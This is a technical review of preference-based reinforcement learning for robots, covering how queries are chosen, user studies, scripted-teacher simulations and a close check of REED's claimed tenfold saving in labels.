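A bound on the number of labels doesn't count the practice a robot needs to produce behaviours worth comparing. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that collects all its behaviours before asking any questions, and proves that this method needs fewer labels than earlier ones. But the robot has to explore widely before it knows anything about what the user wants. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) notes that in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of the robot's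 experience.

In the pole-balancing experiment, training on the true reward used 4,915,200 reward values, while the basic preference algorithm used at most 150 labels. However, the preference algorithm probably needed about 18 times as much policy training. It ran 30 training steps in each of its 30 rounds, and the true-reward figure appears to come from only 50 steps in total.

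## Experiments with people and simple reward functions

Researchers can test whether a few dozen answers are enough by keeping the reward function simple. In most user studies of this kind, the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand, so the software learns only one number per feature. A driving simulator used in many of these studies has four features: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading and distance from other cars. The robot can usually do the task in several ways already, and it uses the answers to learn which one the person prefers.

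### How the software picks a question

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had software create new pairs of simulated drives for people to compare. Most later methods follow the same steps:

1. **Keep a belief**, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights. In practice this is often a sample of about 1,000 sets.
2. **Update it after each answer.** The software multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer, using the Bradley–Terry model. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
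3. **Search for the next pair**, the one whose answer should teach it most about the weights.

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug past its owner, and the reward depends on speed and clearance, the distance the arm keeps from the owner. For simplicity, assume there are only three kinds of owner. The first question compares movement A, which is one unit faster, with movement B, which keeps one unit more clearance. The owner picks A.

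| Owner | Weights for speed and clearance | Belief before | Chance of picking A | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 3 and 1 | 33% | 88% | 59% |
| Balanced | 2 and 2 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Careful | 1 and 3 | 33% | 12% | 8% |

For a hurried owner, A's total reward is higher by 3 − 1 = 2, which gives the 88%. The estimated weights, averaged over the belief, move from 2 and 2 to about 2.5 and 1.5.

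Sadigh and colleagues chose the next pair by volume removal. In the example, the three products add up to 0.5 before rescaling, so the answer removed half of the total probability, or "volume". For each possible pair, they considered the answer that would remove less volume, and they chose the pair for which that amount was largest.

A later criterion, information gain, looks for the pair with the largest value of

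$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the belief about the weights $w$. The first term is large when the software can't predict the answer. The second is small when the owner would answer confidently, whichever kind of owner they are. After the first answer, three possible next questions score as follows:

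| Next pair | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical movements | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| The first pair again | 0.31 | 0.20 bits |
| A is 1.5 units faster, B keeps 2.5 units more clearance | 0.44 | 0.50 bits |

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a pair of identical movements always gets the highest possible score under volume removal, although choosing between them would teach the robot nothing. They conclude that volume removal works in practice because the search tends to get stuck on other pairs before it finds an identical one. Even then, the two options can be hard to tell apart, for example when the robot reaches for a plate at 4.9 metres per second in one and 5.1 in the other.

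Both criteria select one question at a time, without accounting for later questions. For information gain, *Asking Easy Questions* shows that about $2.3n$ questions selected this way provide at least 90% as much information as the best possible plan of $n$ questions. The proof assumes a finite list of possible questions and an exact calculation of the belief.

The same paper tested both criteria on 15 people with simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, and on 12 people with a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in shuffled order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour in both simulated ones. The researchers didn't compare the final behaviour on the Fetch because computing it would have taken too long. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning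 with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard choice for preference learning.

Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum information gain for each question, and the software stops once no question meets its minimum. With a minimum of 0.3 bits, the robot in the example would ask the third question but not the second.

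### Shorter waits and better starting points

A computer can take longer to find the best question than a person takes to answer it. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured average waits of 79 to 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks. At that rate, computing 100 questions would take about two to five hours.

Choosing ten questions at a time reduced the wait to between four and six seconds. The ten highest-scoring questions are often nearly the same, so the paper's best method starts with the top 200. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one, until ten remain. On a simple test system, this took more questions than choosing them one at a time, but fewer than choosing them at random.

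Ten people then answered 150 questions for the driving and tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 for tossing. The information-theoretic minimum for four weights with ten levels each was 25 answers if one in ten was wrong, so people needed roughly three or four times as many. The study had no comparison group, but it found unusual preferences, including one participant's preference for hitting another car over leaving the road.

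Starting with a demonstration is another way to reduce the number of questions a person must answer. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called DemPref, in which the person first steers the robot through the task. The method assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate behaviour they value highly, so weights that give the demonstration a high score become more probable. Comparisons then refine this rough estimate. In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task.

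More demonstrations did not always help. On a simulated reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because the arm was hard to control and the poor demonstrations led the software to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

Fifteen people used DemPref to train a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. They gave the robot one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and separately trained it with five demonstrations alone. These amounts of training had produced similarly accurate rewards in simulation, but people thought the robot did the task better with DemPref, and more of them wanted to use DemPref again. Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the block so strongly that they never reached for the goal when the block was closer.

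But participants didn't rate DemPref as easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, which adds up to 11 minutes for 15 questions. The other group of robots learned from demonstrations alone, so the study also doesn't show how much the careful choice of questions contributed.

### Rewards that can peak in the middle

A weighted sum can't express some simple preferences, such as for a moderate speed. If the reward is a weight times speed, the best speed is always the fastest or slowest possible. Engineers can add a feature such as "distance from walking pace", but they have to guess what people want before asking them.

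In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit almost any smooth curve. It assumes that behaviours with similar features have similar rewards. It also estimates how uncertain the reward is for each behaviour, which the software needs to calculate information gain.

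The researchers tested their method on a version of mini-golf in which a Fetch robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores, which the robot didn't know, and compared pairs of shots. Each method learned from 15 answers per person. Five more questions, chosen at random, tested how well each learned reward predicted the person's answers.

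| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |

Choosing questions and using a flexible model both helped. However, the test had only 50 questions, so 74% is 37 correct predictions and 62% is 31. The difference in ratings is more convincing, because a reward model can predict most choices correctly and still miss the best shot. The method's main limitation is that the calculations become slow when there are many features.

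### Changing the situation as well as the behaviour

A robot can't learn whether its user minds it crossing grass if every route is paved. *CRED* therefore changes the simulated surroundings as well as the robot's behaviour. To prepare a question, the software

1. proposes a situation, such as a different arrangement of objects on a table or different surfaces on a street map;
2. draws several very different sets of weights from its current belief;
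3. works out how the robot should behave in that situation if each set were the true one;
4. finds the pair of these behaviours with the highest information gain;
5. uses the result to propose a better situation, and repeats.

This produces questions such as whether to take a short route over asphalt or a longer one over concrete. Each option would suit some plausible user, so the answer helps distinguish between users. Earlier methods often searched through recordings of random movements, most of which nobody would want.

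In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery robot. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and within ten for the coffee task. Removing either the changing situations or the hypothetical users made the method learn more slowly or end up less accurate.

In the user study, 25 participants answered six questions per task with each of three methods, the paper's own and two alternatives. One alternative generated random movements in random situations and then picked informative pairs from them. The other showed the behaviour that currently seemed best, with some random variation. The table gives median results.

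| | CRED | Random movements and situations | Current best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of comparison (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are good results for six answers, which carry at most six bits of information. CRED's advantages in reward accuracy were all statistically significant except the one over random movements in the coffee task.

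The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, rather than asking for their own preferences, so that there would be a true reward to compare the learned one with. In both tasks one feature had by far the largest weight, and finding that feature probably accounts for much of the correlation. A user who cares about several things to a similar degree might need to answer more questions.

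People also judged arrows drawn on a simulated scene, and the physical robots served only to demonstrate the learned rewards afterwards. *Asking Smarter Questions* justifies using simulation by noting that running arbitrary behaviours on a real robot is unsafe, and that a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviours to compare, even though questions about unacceptable ones can be some of the most useful.

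### What teaching is like for the user

The questions that are most useful to the software can discourage the person answering them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that information gain favours behaviours that score equally under the current estimate but otherwise differ as much as possible. A very different behaviour rarely scores as well as the best one, so these tied options tend to be mediocre. Even as the estimate improves, the user keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and has no sign that the robot is learning.

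Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES, a standard search method that generates behaviours around a central one, asks the user to rank them, and moves the centre towards those ranked highest. The options improve over time, but they are often too similar to rank reliably. CMA-ES-IG generates many more candidates, sorts them into clusters and shows the user the centre of each cluster.

In simulation, which method was more accurate depended on the number of features. Dennler and colleagues measured how closely the estimated weights matched the direction of the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged over 30 rounds of ranking. With four features, information gain scored 0.93 and CMA-ES-IG scored 0.88. With 32 features, information gain scored 0.37 and CMA-ES-IG scored 0.52. Information gain also took over six seconds to prepare each 32-feature question, while CMA-ES-IG took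 about five milliseconds.

The paper reports that on four simulated tasks with four features each, CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 less accurate than the alternatives. Its own averages don't fully support this, because CMA-ES-IG scored 0.80 for choosing a robot's voice and information gain scored 0.85.

Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot called Blossom to make happy, sad and angry gestures. They ranked three behaviours at a time and rated the methods without knowing which one they were rating.

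| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Average rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People liked information gain least overall, although they found it about as easy to use as CMA-ES-IG. The study didn't measure which method learned their preferences most accurately, so some people may have preferred a less accurate one. A less accurate method could still be a reasonable choice if it keeps owners answering questions.

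### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Hejna and Sadigh argue that the reward functions in this line of work are too simple for realistic tasks, and that active query selection is "not significantly more data efficient than random sampling in practice". This is partly self-criticism, since Sadigh also co-wrote the papers on volume removal, batches, DemPref and Gaussian processes.

The first objection is largely correct for teaching a robot a new skill. The mini-golf reward had two features, the DemPref reaching task had three, and the Blossom gestures had six. Nobody has a short list of features that explains how to open a drawer from scratch. Dennler and colleagues had a neural network extract features from recorded behaviour instead of choosing them by hand, but this required 1,000 examples of handovers. The objection is weaker when a robot already knows how to hand over a cup and only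 has to learn how its owner likes it done.

The evidence for the second objection is thin. Hejna and Sadigh cite two papers, but one is about answering questions on images and the other is about active learning in general. In their own experiments, choosing clips on which several neural reward models made different predictions clearly helped a simulated arm learn to open a drawer, but made no difference on some other tasks. They also found that people often couldn't tell the chosen clips apart, so they let users skip questions and included more randomly chosen ones.

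Of the user studies above, only the mini-golf one directly compared chosen questions with random ones, and the chosen questions did better. *Asking Easy Questions* compared two ways of choosing questions, and its simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions. CRED was not compared with random questions either. One of the alternatives also selected informative pairs, and CRED outperformed that method mostly because CRED had better behaviours and situations to choose from.

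The two sides may also mean different things by "random". In the simulated driving and tossing tasks, random questions compared the results of random motor commands. Most of these results are dull, with the car shuffling back and forth or the robot missing the object it should throw, so a good selection method can easily beat random questions. Hejna and Sadigh drew their random clips from a robot that was already learning the task, so many of those clips were probably worth comparing even without a selection method.

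Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues warn that if a test set consists mostly of dull behaviour, random questions can look as good as chosen ones or better, because they train the reward function on more of that behaviour.

Tests with simulated users can also miss how hard movements are for people to interpret. In CRED's simulated delivery task, random movements in random situations were competitive with the full method. With real people, their median correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.78 for CRED. The random movements didn't have to reach the customer, which made them varied and, in theory, informative, but people found them hard to interpret. Simulated users don't have this difficulty because they read the features directly.

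## Simulations with scripted teachers

To teach a robot a skill such as walking from scratch, researchers use neural networks as reward models instead of weighted sums of a few features. Metcalf and colleagues used a method called REED to train such networks, each with well over 100,000 parameters, when they reported their tenfold saving in labels. Like most claims of label efficiency for neural reward models, theirs comes from simulations in which a script answers every question.

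### The tasks and the teachers

Most of these studies use simulated tasks from the same two collections, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. In the Control Suite tasks, a body has to move. Walker has two legs, Quadruped has four, and Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner. In Meta-World, a robot arm handles objects, such as by pressing a button or sweeping a puck into a hole. The policy usually receives exact joint angles and positions instead of camera images, and the true reward gives credit for partial progress.

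Metcalf and colleagues let Walker practise for 500,000 steps. The script gave five labels every 20,000 steps in runs with 50 labels, and 50 every 20,000 steps in runs with 500. For manipulation tasks, the software collected 2,500 labels in roughly 200 sessions of about twelve each. These experiments compare label efficiency with the amount of practice held fixed, whether the robot gets few labels or many.

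The scripts come from B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. They start from the Bradley–Terry model and add two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_A-G_B)}},\qquad G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps. A larger $\beta$ makes the teacher more reliable, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it give less weight to earlier steps.

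| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma=0.9$, so the end of the segment counts most |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Noisy | Uses $\beta=1$, so it errs more often when the totals are close |

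For the myopic teacher, a step ten places before the end counts 35% as much as the last one, and the first of 50 steps counts less than 1% as much. The noisy teacher follows the standard Bradley–Terry model and picks the better segment more than 99% of the time when the totals differ by 5. Metcalf and colleagues changed the skip teacher to discard a random 10% of questions, so it differs little from the oracle.

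Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one fault to measure each fault's effect separately, but real people can be short-sighted, careless and unsure all at once. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well with teachers that never gave wrong answers, but often did poorly with the mistake and noisy teachers. On Quadruped, the equal and skip teachers were more useful than the oracle, possibly because the oracle picks a winner even when two segments differ only slightly, and the reward model then has to learn a difference that hardly matters.

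### Where PEBBLE saves labels

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, combined three ways of getting more out of each label.

The first is to let the robot explore before anyone answers a question. An untrained arm mostly trembles around its starting position, so a person would have to compare one kind of trembling with another. PEBBLE therefore spends the first 10,000 steps or so rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward for a state $s$ is

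$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state the robot has already visited. An arm that keeps returning to the same pose earns little, and an arm that stretches, folds and bumps into the mug earns more. The first real questions can then compare behaviours that differ in ways a teacher cares about.

PEBBLE also selects its questions. One option is disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues used and which here favors pairs on which three reward models disagree. If the models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that A is better for one pair, and all predict 50% for another, the average is 50% for both, but only the first pair has any disagreement. By default, PEBBLE instead used entropy sampling, which favors pairs with predictions close to 50%.

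Both options beat random questions on Quadruped but gave no extra benefit on Walker or Cheetah. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also tried spreading the questions over as many different behaviours as possible, which was no better than random and took longer to compute. They found that questions where the model's prediction was uncertain led to more ties with the equal teacher than other questions did, yet still produced better policies, so the model evidently learns something from a tie on such a question.

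Finally, PEBBLE reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that use fresh experience and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores everything the robot has done and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them each time. Otherwise, if an early reward model gave a high reward for holding the gripper above the mug, the arm would keep learning to hover there long after new labels had corrected the model. Reusing experience mainly reduces the amount of practice the robot needs, but it can also reduce the number of labels, because a policy that improves faster soon produces better behaviour to ask about.

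With 1,400 labels from an oracle, PEBBLE did as well on the three locomotion tasks as SAC with the true reward. With the same number of labels, a modernised version of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse than its equivalent trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues then added PEBBLE's components one at a time on Quadruped. Recalculating old rewards improved the result significantly, and initial exploration improved it further. Adding exploration to the older method also helped on Quadruped and Walker, so the benefit of exploration doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

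### Three additions to PEBBLE

A robot records far more pairs of segments than anyone can label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward model label some of them itself. If the model gives at least a 99% probability that one of two unlabelled segments is better, or 99.9% on some tasks, SURF treats that prediction as a label from the teacher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99% requires a gap of about 4.6 between the segments' total predicted rewards, and 99.9% requires about 6.9. SURF therefore adds only comparisons that are easy for the model. These pseudo-labels provide no new information about what the teacher wants, but they train the model to distinguish more clearly between segments across the robot's experience. They will also reinforce any mistake the model is already confident about.

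SURF's other technique, temporal cropping, takes a random, equal-length stretch from each segment in a labelled pair and keeps the original label. One label can therefore provide many slightly different training pairs. This works if the reason for the preference lasts through most of the segment, as with a steady walk. It is riskier if the teacher preferred one segment because the robot dropped a mug at the end of the other, since the crop can leave out the drop. On one manipulation task, Park and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% with a few hundred labels, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE.

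Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the robot explores once the questions have begun. Their method, RUNE, trains the policy on

$$r=\text{mean}(\hat r_1,\hat r_2,\hat r_3)+\beta_t\,\text{std}(\hat r_1,\hat r_2,\hat r_3),$$

where $\hat r_1$ to $\hat r_3$ are the outputs of the three reward models, std is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ (not the teacher's $\beta$) shrinks as training goes on. If the models score an action 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the bonus is about $0.33\beta_t$. If they all say 0.5, there is no bonus. PEBBLE's initial exploration would reward an arm for finding a new way to wave at the ceiling. RUNE stops rewarding this once the labels have settled that waving is useless, and sends the arm towards behaviour whose value is still in doubt.

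RUNE roughly halved the number of labels in its own tests:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE's success rate | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Sweep into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |

On each task, RUNE did at least as well with the smaller number of labels as PEBBLE did with the larger. But Liang and colleagues ran each condition only five times, so one lucky or unlucky run could account for much of the difference between the methods. PEBBLE's 80% success rate on sweeping with 10,000 labels, for example, has a standard deviation of 40 points, as four complete successes and one complete failure would give.

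Reward models are normally trained only to predict the labels well. Meta-Reward-Net, which Liu, Bai and colleagues published in 2022, also takes a trial step of policy learning with the current rewards, checks how well the result agrees with the labels, and corrects the reward model accordingly. The idea is to judge a reward model by the behaviour it leads to. Metcalf and colleagues caution that the policy might bias the reward it is supposed to learn from, and say the method needs further investigation.

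Researchers are still developing this approach. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) describes an algorithm that solves two nested problems. The inner one finds a policy for a fixed reward, and the outer one adjusts the reward to fit labels on segments from that policy. The testing method has barely changed since 2021. An oracle answers 500 questions chosen by disagreement sampling.

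### How REED learns from unlabelled experience

An ordinary reward model scores each state and action separately, so its training doesn't teach it what an action leads to. Metcalf and colleagues suspect that people judge actions by their outcomes. Nudging a mug from the left and nudging it from behind require different joint movements, but a person will dislike both if they send the mug towards the edge of the table. A reward model that represented the two nudges as similar could learn about both from a label on one.

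REED, short for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics, gives the reward model a second task, which is to predict what happens next. At each update, the software

1. takes a recorded state, the action the robot chose, and the state that followed;
2. turns the state and the action into separate lists of numbers, called encodings, and merges them into one joint encoding;
3. predicts the encoding of the next state from the joint encoding, using only a simple linear function;
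4. encodes the state that really followed, and adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to it.

The reward is a second linear function of the same joint encoding. Because both functions are simple, the encoding must contain most of the useful information about consequences, and the reward can use that information too.

The prediction task needs no teacher, because the robot's record contains the answer. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps. By its last label, Walker has recorded about 200,000 steps, and REED trains the encoder on all of them. The model then only has to learn from the labels which outcomes are good. REED also runs the prediction task before it picks each batch of questions, so the encoder already reflects the robot's latest behaviour.

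Metcalf and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the predictions. If $\hat y$ is the predicted encoding and $y$ the actual one, the distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{distil}}=-\cos(\hat y,y).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, which gives the loss its lowest value, −1. During each adjustment the software holds $y$ fixed and moves only $\hat y$. This loss allows what researchers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every state the same encoding, so every prediction is perfect but the encoding contains no information.

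The contrastive loss, slightly simplified, makes the network pick the true next state out of a group of candidates:

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y,y_k)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, including the true one, and a small $\tau$ amplifies small differences. A collapsed encoder, which treats all states alike, can do no better than chance. With 12 candidates, chance gives a loss of $\log 12\approx2.5$, while a confident correct choice gives a loss near 0, so collapse no longer achieves a low loss.

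### Is the saving tenfold?

Metcalf and colleagues ran REED and the other methods ten times on each task. The locomotion results below, copied from the paper's main table, are normalised returns averaged over all of training, with an oracle as the teacher.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
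| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The Quadruped figures for 50 labels don't match the rest of the paper. The abstract reports that REED reaches 83% of the true-reward policy's performance, and the discussion gives a range of 65% to 85%. But the table lists 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.31 for contrastive REED. A longer table in the appendix lists 0.83 for contrastive REED, as does an earlier version of the paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022). The main table probably swaps the two entries. Its averages over all tasks use the printed values, so correcting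 the error would raise contrastive REED's average from 0.64 to 0.69.

The claim that REED does as well with 50 labels as PEBBLE does with 500 therefore holds on Quadruped, but not quite on Walker or Cheetah. On Walker, REED reaches 0.66 with 50 labels and PEBBLE reaches 0.74 with 500. On Cheetah, the figures are 0.70 and 0.86. Results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.28 in these four cases), so chance could explain either shortfall.

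The appendix also lists PEBBLE's results for numbers of labels in between. Drawing straight lines between them gives a rough idea of how many labels PEBBLE would need to match REED with 50:

| Task | REED with 50 labels | Labels PEBBLE needs to match it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.66 | about 390 | 8 times |
| Quadruped | 0.83 | about 950 | 19 times |
| Cheetah | 0.70 | about 200 | 4 times |

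The saving is roughly tenfold across the three tasks together, but it could be half or twice that on a single task. These figures also use the better version of REED for each task, and someone training a new robot wouldn't know in advance which version that is. Using the contrastive version on every task would lower the saving on Walker only slightly, to about sevenfold.

With 50 labels, SURF was a stronger baseline than PEBBLE. On Cheetah, REED led SURF by 0.15 and PEBBLE by 0.35. With 500 labels, SURF and RUNE did much worse on Cheetah than PEBBLE, which they were meant to improve. Metcalf and colleagues kept the settings from each method's original paper, and those settings may not suit every task.

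Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether the finished reward models would work for a new robot, by freezing them and training policies from scratch. On Quadruped, with more than 200 labels, the new policies learned faster from REED's reward than from the true reward. On Walker, they usually did slightly worse than the policies trained alongside the reward model, probably because the model had become too specialised in the behaviour it had seen.

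The claimed reduction in labels is largest when the robot sees through a camera, but the results are much worse overall. On Walker with camera images, contrastive REED reached 0.28 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE reached 0.11 with 500. On Cheetah, the figures were 0.05 and 0.02. REED needs less than a tenth of PEBBLE's labels here, but mostly because PEBBLE learned almost nothing from 500, and REED's own scores are also low.

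The camera experiments did help explain why REED works. Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with another task that needs no labels, recognising altered copies of the same image. With 50 labels on Walker, this did no better than plain PEBBLE, at 0.06, while the two versions of REED reached 0.18 and 0.28. The improvement therefore came from predicting the consequences of actions, not from extra training on unlabelled data alone.

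### Smaller gains in manipulation

On the two Meta-World tasks, the distillation version of REED collapsed. Objects in these tasks move slowly, so consecutive states are very similar. The average cosine similarity between any two recorded states was 0.9, so an encoder that gave every state the same representation would already be nearly right. The contrastive version still worked, but it saved far fewer labels than in the locomotion tasks.

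Metcalf and colleagues also tested REED's network change on its own. PEBBLE's reward model takes in the state and action together, whereas REED has to encode them separately before merging them. The table includes results for PEBBLE with this change but without the prediction task.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Changed network only | REED, contrastive | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
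| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sweep into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

With 2,500 labels, REED did about as well at pressing the button as PEBBLE did with 5,000 (0.48 in the appendix). For sweeping, PEBBLE would need nearly 7,000 labels to match REED's 2,500. PEBBLE therefore needs two to three times as many labels as REED for manipulation, but with 10,000 labels REED had no advantage in button pressing.

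Even this smaller gain may not come from predicting consequences. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the changed network makes no meaningful difference, which fits their locomotion results. With 500 labels on Walker, the changed network alone scored 0.68, against 0.74 for PEBBLE and 0.90 for contrastive REED. But with 2,500 labels on the manipulation tasks, it scored higher alone than the full method did. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the prediction task may not have done harm, but these results show no sign that it helped.

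Household robots would mostly handle objects, so the manipulation results matter more for the argument that robots can learn from few labels. On the sweeping task, even a policy trained with 10,000 perfect labels earned less than half the average return of one trained on the true reward.

### What wrong answers cost

The results so far assume a teacher that never errs. Metcalf and colleagues report that REED's advantage is especially large with the mistake and noisy teachers, but their appendix gives a more mixed picture. These are normalised returns on Quadruped with 500 labels:

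| Teacher | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Noisy | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Mistake | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

On Quadruped, when one answer in ten is wrong, REED loses over 40% of its return and most of its lead over PEBBLE. Extra labels don't make up for this. With 2,000 labels from the mistake teacher, contrastive REED reached 0.70, about the same as with 100 labels from the oracle (0.67). In information theory, a 10% error rate only doubles the number of answers needed, so the reward model uses flawed answers very inefficiently. Quadruped is an extreme case. On Walker with 500 labels, mistakes lowered contrastive REED's score only from 0.90 to 0.81, and its lead over PEBBLE grew slightly.

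Imperfect teachers also change the ranking of the methods. Averaged over several tasks, label counts and teacher types, contrastive REED scored 0.68, SURF 0.54, PEBBLE 0.53, Meta-Reward-Net 0.50 and RUNE 0.46. SURF's improvement over PEBBLE almost disappears, and Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE, which also add to PEBBLE, do worse than PEBBLE alone.

A 10% error rate may be optimistic, given how often people in Lyu and colleagues' study changed their answers to repeated pairs. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, put realistic error rates between 5% and 38%. They argue that the Bradley–Terry approach is partly responsible for the harm these errors do, because a model trained to reproduce every ranking will also learn the wrong ones.

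Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, splits the pairs, putting all the preferred segments in one group and all the rejected ones in another, and trains a network to tell the groups apart. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the preferred group as a whole, so a few segments in the wrong group have little influence. Rajaram and colleagues took labels that people had given to recorded behaviour in standard simulated tasks and deliberately reversed some of them. SARA's results stayed stable with up to 20% of the labels reversed, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. With 40% reversed, every method got worse.

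SARA hasn't been shown to reduce the number of labels needed, as REED has. The robots in these tests learned from a fixed set of recordings and couldn't produce new behaviour for the teacher to judge. SARA might help when a robot has many unreliable labels, whereas REED's locomotion results are strongest with a few reliable ones.

### What the script provides besides labels

Scripted teachers let researchers change one part of a method and measure the effect. The changed-network test would have been impractical with human volunteers because it covered six teachers, four tasks and several numbers of labels, with ten runs of each. For this reason, the finding that REED needs several times fewer labels than PEBBLE in simulated locomotion is reasonably secure.

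But these experiments use the true reward to choose settings as well as to answer preference questions. Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm in B-Pref separately for every task. Park and colleagues used a stricter confidence threshold on some tasks than on others, and Metcalf and colleagues varied REED's learning rates and batch sizes between tasks. Finding the best setting requires training policies with several settings and measuring how well each policy performs. In simulation, the true reward provides that measurement without human effort. A user at home would have to judge the policies in person or accept settings chosen for other tasks, which may work less well. The published label counts don't include this extra judging or reflect any loss in performance.

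The simulations also leave out the physical risks of practice. PEBBLE initially rewards a robot for getting into as many unfamiliar positions as it can, and RUNE later encourages behaviour whose value is uncertain. A simulated arm can hit the table thousands of times while exploring, but a physical arm could break itself or something else before the teacher is asked the first question.

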